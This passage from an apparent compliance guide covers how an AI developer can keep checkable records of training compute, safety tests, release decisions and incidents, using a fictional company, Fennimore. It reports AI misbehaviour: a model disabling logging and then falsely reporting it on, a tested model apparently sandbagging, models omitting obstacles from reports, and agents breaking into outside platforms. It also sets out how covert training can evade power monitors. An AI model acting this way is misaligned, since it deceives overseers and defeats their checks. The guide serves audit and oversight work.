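The larger model's compute matters, but adding it to the smaller model's total produces the absurd results above. The developer could instead record it on a separate line beside the total, so that an auditor could see that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations learned from one trained with 3 × 10^26. No law discussed here requires this, but it takes almost no effort.

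### The counting policy

Fennimore needs a written policy that settles these choices before the next run starts. Once staff know that a total is 1.03 × 10^26, any decision to leave out synthetic data will look like an attempt to get under the threshold, even if the reasons are good. The same decision is much easier to defend if it was documented six months before the run.

Fennimore's policy has eight rules:

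- The count for a model starts with its main pre-training run and includes all later training by the company. A version built from another model starts from that model's total.
- Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merged parameters and private synthetic data all count, including discarded samples and the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning.
- Evaluations, recomputation and abandoned runs don't count, unless a checkpoint from an abandoned run ends up in the model.
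- The compute behind any parent model goes on a separate line, with the source of the figure. If Fennimore can't find the figure, it says so.
- Staff use the architecture-based method for pre-training and the hardware-based method for everything else, and check pre-training with both. Someone has to explain any gap of more than 10%.
- U means operations achieved divided by peak operations. H is the peak at the precision of the run, and P is the number of parameters active per token.
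- Staff make an estimate before each run, update it monthly and finalise it within 30 days of the end. They give a range with every figure and round only the final total.
- Fennimore treats any model with an estimate above 7.7 × 10^25 as over the US threshold, because a 30% error could put it there.

Fennimore chose the 10% and 30-day limits itself, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones. It matters more that the policy names one person who decides doubtful cases and records the reason. Changes to the policy should apply only to runs that start afterwards. If Fennimore restates an old total, it should show the result under both versions of the policy.

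The rules outside the company will also change. The Commission planned to review its compute thresholds in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report on an internal note. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would reconsider the US threshold at least every two years. Fennimore should therefore store each component of a total separately, so that it can recalculate the total under a new rule by adding up different rows. If it keeps only the total of 1.03 × 10^26, it will have to reconstruct the components from old logs whenever a regulator changes the definition.

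## Keeping compute records that can be checked

Fennimore's counting policy sets out how staff calculate a total from chips and hours. An auditor will also ask where those figures came from and whether any chips or hours are missing. The EU requires a documented compute total, and a US developer can't show whether it is above or below 10^26 operations without something like a compute ledger, though no law discussed here requires one by name.

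A good ledger also contains much of what Erben and colleagues think developers should keep for regulators, such as the hardware used in each phase, the measured utilisation and the length of training. Developers can put the rest of the list, mainly the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate, in a file attached to each entry.

### The ledger, field by field

| Field | What it holds | System that produces it | Likely mistake |
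|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One number for the whole run, including restarts | Job scheduler | Each restart looks like a new, smaller run |
| Purpose | Pre-training, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, synthetic data or experiment | Form that staff complete before the job can start | "Experiment" becomes the default |
| Parent checkpoint | Hash of the model the run started from, or "none" | Training software | Staff type a product name |
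| Hardware | Chip type and number, site, owner or supplier | Cluster inventory, cloud account | Chips that join halfway through are missing |
| Start and end | Times in one time zone, with pauses | Job scheduler | The start is the announced date, not the first job |
| Measured utilisation | Operations achieved divided by peak | Performance counters on the chips | Staff copy the "busy" figure from a dashboard |
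| Operations | Total and range for each stage | A script that reads the fields above | Somebody types in a rounded total |
| Resulting checkpoint | Hash of the saved model, or "none kept" | Weight storage | A later save overwrites the file |
| Approver | Name and date | Ticket system | The approval is later than the start |

Software should fill in every field except the purpose and the approver, since an auditor has to check anything that people copy by hand.

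The utilisation figure in the hardware formula has to come from the chips' own counters. Many engineers instead calculate it by dividing the architecture-based total, 6 × P × D, by the chips' peak capacity. If Fennimore puts that percentage into the hardware formula, it gets the architecture-based total back, so comparing the two methods proves nothing.

Fennimore gives a separate entry to each run above 10^23 operations, which is about what 1,000 of its chips do in three days. It records smaller jobs as monthly totals for each project, so that all the hours are still counted. Failed and abandoned runs stay on the list with a note of what happened to them. Any job that produces a model somebody later uses gets its own entry, whatever its size, because the compute count for a version of Heron starts from Heron's total.

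### Why the direction of testing matters

Tracing Fennimore's ledger entries to the job logs would expose a made-up run but could not reveal one that nobody had entered, just as checking a company's recorded sales can't reveal unrecorded ones. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from something the training team doesn't control, such as installed chips, cloud bills or electricity use, and work back to the ledger.

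Omitted runs are the main worry because they can make a company appear not to be covered by the law. Invented runs still matter because someone could use one to hide an omission. For example, a false entry reading "data cleaning, 2,000 chips, 14 days" would account for the hours that a hidden training run used. The auditor should test for both and spend more of the time on omissions.

The job scheduler's records are also incomplete, because an engineer with the right access can log in to a machine directly and start a job without the scheduler recording it. Fennimore therefore starts from the chips, using suppliers' invoices and a physical count.

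*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such a count would work for export controls. Inspectors would check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, look for tampered labels and test that the equipment runs. The last step would help catch non-working replicas. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China, in which such replicas, with serial-number stickers attached, stood in for the missing servers.

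A compute auditor worries more about chips that the company has but doesn't list than about chips that have disappeared, which are the concern of export inspectors. The useful test is therefore to pick machines on the data centre floor and look for them in the inventory.

### Reconciling one quarter

Fennimore tries its first reconciliation for January to March 2027, the first full quarter after it stopped deleting logs. The quarter has 2,160 hours, so 24,000 chips provide 51.84 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip for one hour).

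| Item | Million chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 51.84 | Suppliers' invoices and the physical count |
| Logged to jobs | 47.0 | Scheduler history |
| Down for repair | 2.1 | Repair tickets |
| Idle | 1.6 | Activity counters on the chips |
| Unexplained | 1.14 | |

Fennimore has to measure idle hours. If it counted every hour without a job as idle, the last line would always be zero and the reconciliation could never reveal a discrepancy.

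The unexplained hours are 2.2% of the total. At Heron's 40% utilisation they convert to

1.14 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^24 operations

The gap is 1.6% of the 10^26 threshold, and would be about 4% even at the chips' full peak speed. It could push a model over the threshold only if the model's recorded total were already above about 9.8 × 10^25, and Fennimore treats anything above 7.7 × 10^25 as over the threshold anyway. The gap is therefore not material to deciding which models the law covers.

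But the same 1.6 × 10^24 operations would be enough to fine-tune Heron on almost 700 billion tokens, a very large amount of further training. An auditor concerned about unlisted models would want to know what the chips were doing.

When Fennimore investigates, it finds that 0.58 million chip-hours, scattered across the whole cluster, went on starting up and clearing out machines between jobs. Another 0.35 million came from a single block of 400 chips that ran for 36 days. An engineer had logged in directly and fine-tuned Heron to sort customer complaints, and the support team was already using the result. The run took only 5 × 10^23 operations, but Heron's training compute counts toward the new model's total, so Fennimore has to treat it as another model above the threshold that nobody has assessed. The remaining 0.21 million chip-hours, or 0.4% of the total, stay unexplained, and Fennimore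 notes this in the file.

Fennimore then sets two limits for future quarters. Staff investigate any unexplained total above 0.5% and any block of more than 100 chips that goes missing for over a day. The second limit alone would have caught the complaints model. The 0.5% limit is Fennimore's own choice, and a company with a much larger cluster should set a lower one, because 0.5% of a million chips is 5,000 chips.

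### Jobs with the wrong label

The larger risk is in the 47.0 million explained hours. Suppose 16 million of them carry labels such as evaluation, customer service or small experiment, which keep them out of any model's total. At 40% utilisation, those hours amount to 2.3 × 10^25 operations, 14 times the unexplained gap. A reconciliation that left no hours unexplained would still miss a training run recorded under one of these labels.

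The best way to test the records is to start from the weight storage. Someone outside the training team lists every new checkpoint saved during the quarter and asks which job wrote it. A job that only answers customers' questions does not need to save a new model. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could also spot large training runs from the hardware alone, because few other jobs need tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks. An implausible stated purpose should raise questions too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

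Most mislabeling will be unintentional. An engineer might correctly label a run as an experiment in May, and a product team might then decide in August to ship the result. Fennimore lets staff change a run's recorded purpose by adding a dated line with a reason, and requires a new line whenever a team starts using a checkpoint from an experiment.

### Split runs, cut-off dates and lost logs

A run above the threshold can also be missed when its compute is split between records. If two sites record their parts under separate run identifiers, one may list 6 × 10^25 operations and the other 5 × 10^25, and neither entry reaches the threshold. A shared run identifier prevents this. If the parts ran one after the other, the parent checkpoint links them even when the identifiers differ.

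Dividing a run between companies is harder to deal with. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives adds affiliates' revenue and spending together, but its counting rule refers only to training that "the developer" applies. A group might therefore argue that two subsidiaries sharing a run each stay below 10^26. Fennimore keeps one ledger for the whole group and records the legal entity on every entry, so it can calculate the total for each subsidiary or for the group.

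A run that crosses the end of a quarter needs two calculations, one that splits the compute by quarter and one that totals it for the model. Suppose the whole cluster trains a model from 20 December 2027 to 12 January 2028. Each quarter's reconciliation counts only the hours that fall within it, which amount to about 1.0 × 10^25 operations on either side of New Year, while the model's total is 2.0 × 10^25. If staff put the whole run in January, December will show a large gap and January will contain more hours than the cluster has. Fennimore also converts every record to one time zone, because a supplier that bills in California time closes the quarter eight hours after a scheduler that uses Greenwich time.

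Lost logs are probably the most common problem, and the cause is usually routine cleanup. Schedulers delete old job histories, and training software overwrites the last checkpoint to free up space. Fennimore exports the scheduler's history every night to storage that doesn't allow changes. Each night's file includes the hash of the previous night's file, so anyone who altered an old record would have to alter every later file too. Once a month the company sends the latest hash to its outside lawyers, who keep it.

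Giving the lawyers a hash of the records costs very little, but it proves only that nobody has changed the records since the lawyers received it. It does not reveal entries that were false when they were made. When staff correct a mistake, they leave the original line in place and add a new one that refers to it.

### Rented capacity

The cluster reconciliation can't find jobs that ran on another company's chips. To find those, Fennimore searches supplier invoices, company card statements and staff expense claims for payments to any cloud provider. This search would find another account like the one a team opened on a company card.

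An invoice may include chip-hours that were reserved but never used. Suppose Fennimore reserves 3,000 chips for the quarter and pays for 6.48 million chip-hours, while its job logs add up to 5.9 million. The difference may be unused capacity, but Fennimore needs the provider's usage data to show that.

Cloud providers usually give customers a SOC report, in which an independent accountant assesses the provider's controls. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, and SOC 2 covers security and related subjects such as availability. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, so it is the better one to request.

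Neither kind of SOC report confirms that Fennimore used 5.9 million chip-hours. At best, a SOC report gives an auditor a reason to trust the system that counted the hours, and only if the accountant examined that system. Fennimore has to check this in the report's description of its scope. It should also check the dates, because a report that covers the period up to September provides no evidence about December. Providers often cover the gap with a letter, but the letter is only the provider's own statement. SOC reports also list controls that the customer has to run itself, such as removing the accounts of people who leave, and an auditor may ask for proof that Fennimore runs these controls.

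A usage statement that the provider sends straight to the auditor would be better evidence, for the same reason that financial auditors write directly to a client's bank. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version of this, in which developers ask their cloud providers for data to prove compliance. They point out that the data are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are closely connected, and that a developer could still divide its work among several providers.

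Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers as "novel" and of medium effectiveness, so a provider may not have a procedure for audit requests. Fennimore should cover such requests in the contract at the next renewal, well before an auditor needs the answer.

### Records of AI spending

Developers would need spending records to tell whether they had passed the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion or $10 billion threshold, though the bill wouldn't explicitly require them to keep any. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, including fine-tuning and modification, regardless of how the company accounts for them. The test covers a 36-month period, includes affiliates, and is repeated on the first day of every month.

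Ordinary accounts won't produce this number because they spread the cost of a cluster over several years, while the bill appears to count it when the company pays or becomes liable. Suppose Fennimore bought its cluster for $700 million in March 2025 and spends $15 million a month on other AI development. On 1 March 2028, the previous 36 months include the purchase, and the total is $1.24 billion. On 1 April, the purchase drops out and the total falls to $540 million, so Fennimore would no longer be a large frontier developer.

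The answer for March also depends on how much of the cluster's use counts as development. If 65% of its chip-hours went to development and the rest to serving customers, the total is $995 million. At 66%, it is just over $1 billion. The bill has no rule for dividing shared costs. The ledger and job history are the best available evidence for the split, which is another reason to fill in the purpose field accurately.

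Fennimore keeps a monthly schedule of AI spending by legal entity, with supporting invoices and a written method for dividing payroll and shared hardware costs. It leaves out payments between its own companies, which would otherwise count twice. Fennimore is preparing for a proposal whose definitions Congress may change, but its finance department already has almost all of the information.

### What hardware and cryptography could add

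Researchers are working on ways to check compute without trusting the company's records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer proves that none of its jobs contributed to a run above a threshold and that all its jobs add up to the capacity of its data centres. The arithmetic is the same as in Fennimore's reconciliation, but the hardware would produce tamper-proof receipts for each job.

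That hardware doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues said in 2025 that the technology for secure logging on the chips was not available. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* expected sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years. Experts' estimates in the report for hardware strong enough to use between rival states ranged from two years to never. The report suggested starting with cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting. Fennimore's nightly hashes are a simple example of such a trail.

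Confirming that a declared run took place is the easier problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. An auditor could do something similar at Fennimore by taking two checkpoints saved an hour apart, rerunning the training from the first with the logged data and settings, and comparing the result with the second. On the full cluster this would use 24,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the quarter's capacity. The results probably won't match exactly, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so Fennimore and the auditor should agree beforehand on how large a difference is acceptable.

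Finding undeclared runs is much harder, and most of the recent work uses electrical measurements that the operator can't easily falsify. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector trained only on declared work (idling and answering prompts) flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways.

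The detector depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training into the 340 used to set the alarm level, the detector stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade it.

Power readings from a whole data centre are noisier than those from one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the regular power swings of training, which occur as thousands of chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected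 at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, that disguise also required roughly twice the compute or more. All the power data was simulated, and other loads with a similar rhythm caused false alarms.

Fennimore says openly that it trains models on its main cluster, so detecting training there wouldn't tell an auditor much. It could be useful at a site that the company says only serves customers. At the main cluster, the auditor needs to know the amount of compute, and power is a poor guide to that. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times everything the machine could do in its declared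 format. With the tightest extra checks they considered, it fell to 5.9% of that capacity.

If Fennimore's chips behaved like the Nvidia A100s in those measurements, 5.9% of a quarter's peak capacity would be 1.1 × 10^25 operations, nearly seven times the gap found in the ordinary reconciliation. The scheduler's logs and a physical count are therefore far more precise than a power meter, provided nobody has falsified them. Electricity bills are still worth collecting, mainly because they can reveal a whole site missing from the company's list.

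A different approach records everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that the storage for a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The method is meant to show that no undeclared jobs ran, but it doesn't check whether the declared jobs followed the rules.

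### What an auditor can do without them

Most of these methods are designed for treaties between governments that don't trust each other. Illinois law gives an auditor a right to the developer's materials, so methods that need the developer's cooperation, such as rerunning part of a job, are more practical in a company audit than under a treaty.

An auditor in 2028 will probably rely on ordinary techniques. They can watch staff export the scheduler's history, to make sure nobody edits it, and then redo the quarterly reconciliation from the export. Chip suppliers and cloud providers can confirm quantities directly to the auditor. The auditor can also pick models that staff currently use and trace their parent checkpoints back to a run that started from scratch, checking that the ledger includes every step.

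The two methods of calculating compute provide another check, though outsiders would have to apply it loosely. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and suggest that regulators treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. An auditor with Fennimore's own counters and token logs can hold Fennimore to the 10% limit in its policy. The auditor could also check whether a model performs much better than its declared compute would predict. Such a result can have innocent explanations, such as better data, so it is a reason to ask more questions but isn't proof on its own.

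Someone who controls the records could still hide a training run with help from colleagues, especially on hardware that an outside company paid for. In that case, the best evidence may come from staff. A run near 10^26 operations needs engineers, data and approval for a very large bill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programmes could work even when a developer spreads training over many small clusters. An auditor should interview engineers separately from their managers, and ask to see any concerns about unrecorded runs that staff have raised through the internal channel Illinois requires.

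## Keeping records of safety tests, release decisions and incidents

With a compute ledger, Fennimore can show an auditor which models it trained. The audit mostly covers what the company did about those models' risks. Illinois law doesn't require a file for each safety test, but without one a developer will struggle to prove that it followed its framework and that its published summaries are true.

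### One biology test, from threshold to release

Fennimore plans to release its next model, Egret, on 12 October 2027. In its framework, Fennimore promises not to release a model that scores 40% or more on a biology test without adding extra safeguards. The test has 400 questions, and in each one the model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The evaluation file holds everything about this one test.

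| Step | What Fennimore keeps | What the record prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The framework version in force, with its date and hash | Arguments about which limit applied |
| Test plan | Signed on 2 August, before the first run. The highest valid score counts, and a score within 5 points of the threshold counts as over it | Staff choosing the rules after seeing the score |
| Model | Hash of the tested checkpoint | Testing one model and releasing another |
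| Test version | Hashes of the question set and the grading software | Easier or harder questions changing the score unnoticed |
| Prompts and tools | Exact instructions, tools allowed, answer length, safeguards off | A low score that comes from a handicap |
| Raw outputs | All 1,200 answers from three runs | Reliance on a summary slide |
| Scoring | A mark for each answer, and 80 answers that two biologists also graded by hand | Mistakes by the automatic grader |
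| Failed and repeated attempts | Run 1: 31%, void because a fault cut off 60 answers. Run 2: 36%. Run 3: 38%, with better instructions | Reporting only the most convenient run |
| Reviewer | Name, date and what the reviewer rechecked | A signature from someone who read nothing |
| Conclusion | "38% is within 5 points of the threshold, so we treat Egret as over it" | A score that nobody interpreted |
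| Decision | Release with a filter on biology questions, with the approver's name and the date | Doubt about who accepted the risk |
| Dissent | One tester's objection, and the reply | A false impression that everyone agreed |

The 5-point margin allows for chance variation in the score. For a score near 38% on 400 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 400), or 4.8 points either way. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has similarly treated models as over a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and that it regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

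The plan also has to define a valid run. Developers benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so an auditor will be most suspicious of a void run with a high score. Run 1 raises no such suspicion. Egret answered 124 of the 400 questions correctly, which is 31%, but it finished only 340 answers, and 124 is 36% of those. Run 2 also scored 36%. The auditor can only calculate the 36% for run 1 if Fennimore kept the cut-off answers.

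If each answer runs to 20,000 tokens, storing all 1,200 answers takes about 100 megabytes, less than a short video. Incidents in 2026 showed that developers must keep test records where the tested model can't alter them, and OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

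If the hash of the tested checkpoint equals the hash of the released one, this check takes a minute. The hashes often differ for a good reason. Developers commonly compress a model before release by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run and changes the hash. Fennimore therefore keeps the record of the compression job, with the hashes of the input and output files, and repeats 100 of the biology questions on the compressed version. If anyone trained the model further between the test and the release, Fennimore has to rerun the whole test.

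A product name doesn't identify a single model, because the version behind the name can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with a model released in September, warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of them and may differ from the scores at launch. Someone comparing an old model's results across two such reports could therefore be comparing two different sets of parameters. Fennimore files every result under the hash, and separately lists which hash customers received as "Egret" and when.

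The released product also includes the safeguards around the checkpoint. Fennimore approved Egret on condition that the biology filter stays on, so the file needs a test of the filter itself and a log of any change to its settings. OpenAI's governance framework has a useful practice for approvals: when the company accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Egret's approval lapses if Fennimore trains the model further or connects it to laboratory software. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit findings to expire once their assumptions fail.

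### Finding tests that nobody listed

To check that the list of tests is complete, an auditor should start from the checkpoint. The weight storage system logs every job that opened Egret's checkpoint file, and each job should belong to a listed test, a training run, a compression job or a service for users. Any job left over may be a test that someone abandoned when the score looked bad, or an engineer's harmless experiment, and the auditor will have to read its output to find out which.

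Developers also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page are meant to hijack a model, because recent models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. That is a sensible reason, and an auditor could confirm it from the old scores. But a developer could also drop a test because its new model had started to do worse, so Fennimore keeps the last few scores of every retired test, along with the date and reason it was retired.

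When a safety test changes, developers should run the old and new versions on the same model. Readers can then tell whether scores changed because of the test or the model. After publishing GPT-6 Astra's results, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as people intend, and added the model's scores on the new versions in an appendix.

### Repeating the result

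An auditor who reruns the biology test will almost certainly get a different score, because language models generate text partly at random. Chance alone could put two runs of a 400-question test nearly 7 points apart, so the gap between Egret's 36% and 38% doesn't show that the better instructions helped.

Seven points is an upper limit on the spread, which is usually smaller because a model gets many questions right or wrong every time. Fennimore can measure the spread by running the unchanged test five times and filing the scores. A later rerun at 37% would then confirm the result, but Fennimore would need to explain a rerun at 50%.

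A test score may change because of a simple mistake. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra went on the market, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. OpenAI recorded the correction in a public change log, which is good practice. An auditor would want such an entry backed by records of the wrong score, the faulty setting and any decisions that relied on that score.

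If Fennimore grades the answers automatically with another company's model and that company withdraws it, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly. An auditor can still check any new grader against the 80 answers that the biologists marked by hand.

### Thresholds that move

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document that sets its risk thresholds just as its models approached or crossed them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. That is a plausible reason, and OpenAI also tightened several safeguards at the same time, but a developer that loosened its limits would give much the same reason. An auditor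 therefore needs the old text, the new text and the date of each test result.

Fennimore's rule holds each model to the threshold in force when staff sign its test plan. A stricter threshold adopted later applies immediately, but a looser one applies only from the next model.

Some frameworks let a company adjust its safety requirements in certain circumstances. OpenAI's 2025 framework, quoted in Fortune (2025), allows this if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An auditor could check whether the company used such a clause properly if its records named the rival's system and the missing safeguards, and showed who made the decision and when. Without that record, the company could cite the clause to justify almost any change.

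OpenAI also says that deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This is reasonable, since a single score can mislead in either direction, but it gives an auditor little to check. A developer can fix this by writing down its reason whenever its judgement departs from the score. Suppose Egret had scored 46% and the reviewers had decided that it was still under the threshold because the questions had leaked onto the web. The file should include the leaked pages, and Fennimore should apply the same reasoning to the next model that fails the test.

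Records need to show the order of events as well as the reasoning behind decisions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and on 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused. An auditor could check that the requirements came first by comparing their date with the job's start time.

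### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and reporting back what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off, because the model was also less likely than its predecessors to give up on difficult tasks. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

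Holding the model back looks like the right call on these facts. An auditor would still need a good deal more than the public has:

- the names and versions of the two evaluations, and both models' scores on the same version;
- the bar itself, with proof that someone wrote it down before the results came in;
- the concerns in the researchers' own words, with dates;
- the alternatives OpenAI considered, such as more training or a release to fewer users;
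- the person or committee that decided, and how they weighed persistence against staying in scope.

The release standard is the most important of these, because "worse than the previous model" and "below the minimum" are different rules. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2, in November, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

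That sounds close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have a good explanation. GPT-6.2 may have slipped by much less, or its better behaviour elsewhere may have made up for it. Outsiders can't tell whether the release standard is the same as it was in September, but an auditor with both files could find out by comparing the scores.

A model that never reaches customers also needs no transparency report, so the file may be the only lasting evidence of the decision not to release it. Staff may still be using the model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's May text, the framework should cover the review before a developer deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The file on a shelved model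 should therefore give the date of each stage and show whether staff lost access when the company cancelled the release.

Records of refused releases are valuable evidence for the developer too. An auditor who finds 20 approvals and no refusals cannot tell whether the reviewers would ever turn a model down.

### Recording dissent

Egret's dissenting tester noticed that in 31 of the 400 answers, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was probably taking a test, and suspected that Egret was holding back. The reviewer had those 31 questions reworded to look like ordinary requests, and Egret got 14 right instead of 11. That would raise the score from 38% to just under 39%. The conclusion stayed the same because Fennimore was already treating the model as over the threshold, but the file now includes the objection and the retest results.

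Anyone who disagrees with a decision should write their own entry, and the person who decides should reply in writing. Nobody should edit either text afterwards. If nobody objects, the file should list the people who had the chance to object, because a blank space could also mean that no one was asked.

Staff may write less frankly if they expect auditors and regulators to read their words, and some companies will prefer to settle disagreements in conversation. Leaving disagreements out of the record would be a mistake when a model's score is close to a threshold, because an auditor would find it hard to believe that everyone had agreed. Staff who don't want to sign an objection can use the anonymous channel that Illinois requires.

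### Outside evaluators' work

Illinois transparency reports must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in the risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside evaluators' work.

For each evaluator, Fennimore keeps the contract, the hash of the model it supplied, the access it gave and the dates. It also keeps every draft report, along with the comments it sent back. Brundage and colleagues think a company should get a structured chance to correct factual errors, and these drafts and comments show how Fennimore used that chance. Telling an evaluator that it tested the July checkpoint instead of the August one is a correction, but asking it to replace "serious" with "limited" is pressure to soften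 the finding. Fennimore should also keep records for evaluators whose work ended without a report.

The contractor that ran Heron's biology tests still holds the only copy of the raw answers. Some of them may be dangerous to circulate, so Fennimore doesn't ask for them all. Instead, it amends the contract to require the contractor to keep the answers for as long as Fennimore keeps its own file, give Fennimore a hash of the set, and let the auditor read the answers at the contractor's office.

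### Models that staff use

California and Illinois both require large developers to send regular summaries of the risk from internal use, and California exempts those reports from public records requests. Confidentiality makes it easier for developers to be candid, but the quality of a summary still depends on the underlying assessment.

Fennimore's quarterly file lists each model in use, the teams that have access, what the model can do, such as change code or reach the internet, and what changed during the quarter. Suppose staff assess Heron Code on 3 April, when it can only suggest code, and on 10 May an engineer lets it change code without asking. If Fennimore sends a summary on 30 June based on the April assessment, it will wrongly say that Heron Code can only suggest code. A change in permissions should therefore trigger a new assessment, and the access-control system can send the alert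 automatically.

GPT-6 Astra's system card describes controls that need their own records. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI restricted access for an initial period. Monitoring software alerted people who could stop a job, and OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new rules. An auditor would ask for the test results, the dates of the restricted period, a sample of alerts with the response to each, and the list of paused jobs.

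### Proving when the clock started

The 72-hour reporting limit covers only critical safety incidents. Under the May text, these include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fennimore practises with an invented case involving Heron Code.

| Time, November 2027 | Event | 72 hours would end |
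|---|---|---|
| Saturday 6th, 02:10 | An automatic alert reports that logging has stopped on one machine | Tuesday, 02:10 |
| Saturday 6th, 09:00 | An engineer restarts logging and closes the ticket as a routine fault | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| Monday 8th, 14:00 | A reviewer reads the transcript and sees that Heron Code switched logging off and then reported that it was on | Thursday, 14:00 |
| Tuesday 9th, 11:00 | The safety team decides that this meets the legal definition | Friday, 11:00 |

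Under the law, the reporting period starts when the developer has the facts. The reviewer had them on Monday, so Fennimore should plan to report by Thursday at 14:00, even if its lawyers might prefer to count from Tuesday. An official might argue that the period started on Saturday, when the engineer saw the alert. Fennimore could answer that "logging stopped" doesn't suggest deception on its own, but it would need a record of the alert exactly as the engineer saw it. If the ticket says only "routine fault", Fennimore can't show what the engineer knew.

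The text doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. OpenAI's researchers report suspected misalignment to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Days could pass before a leader reads such a report, so it is safest to assume that the reporting period starts when the first employee learns of an incident. A developer doesn't have to finish its investigation before reporting, because the May text lets it file an amended report later. It should also have a faster process for emergencies, since the deadline shortens to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

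The log should record how each incident came to light. OpenAI's governance framework lists automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press among its sources of information about incidents. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents in 2026 only after outsiders had reported them.

Companies need to document decisions not to report an incident as carefully as they document the incidents they report. The Business Times cites a Reuters story that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be a fair classification, but a note written in the spring would be better evidence for it than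 a later explanation.

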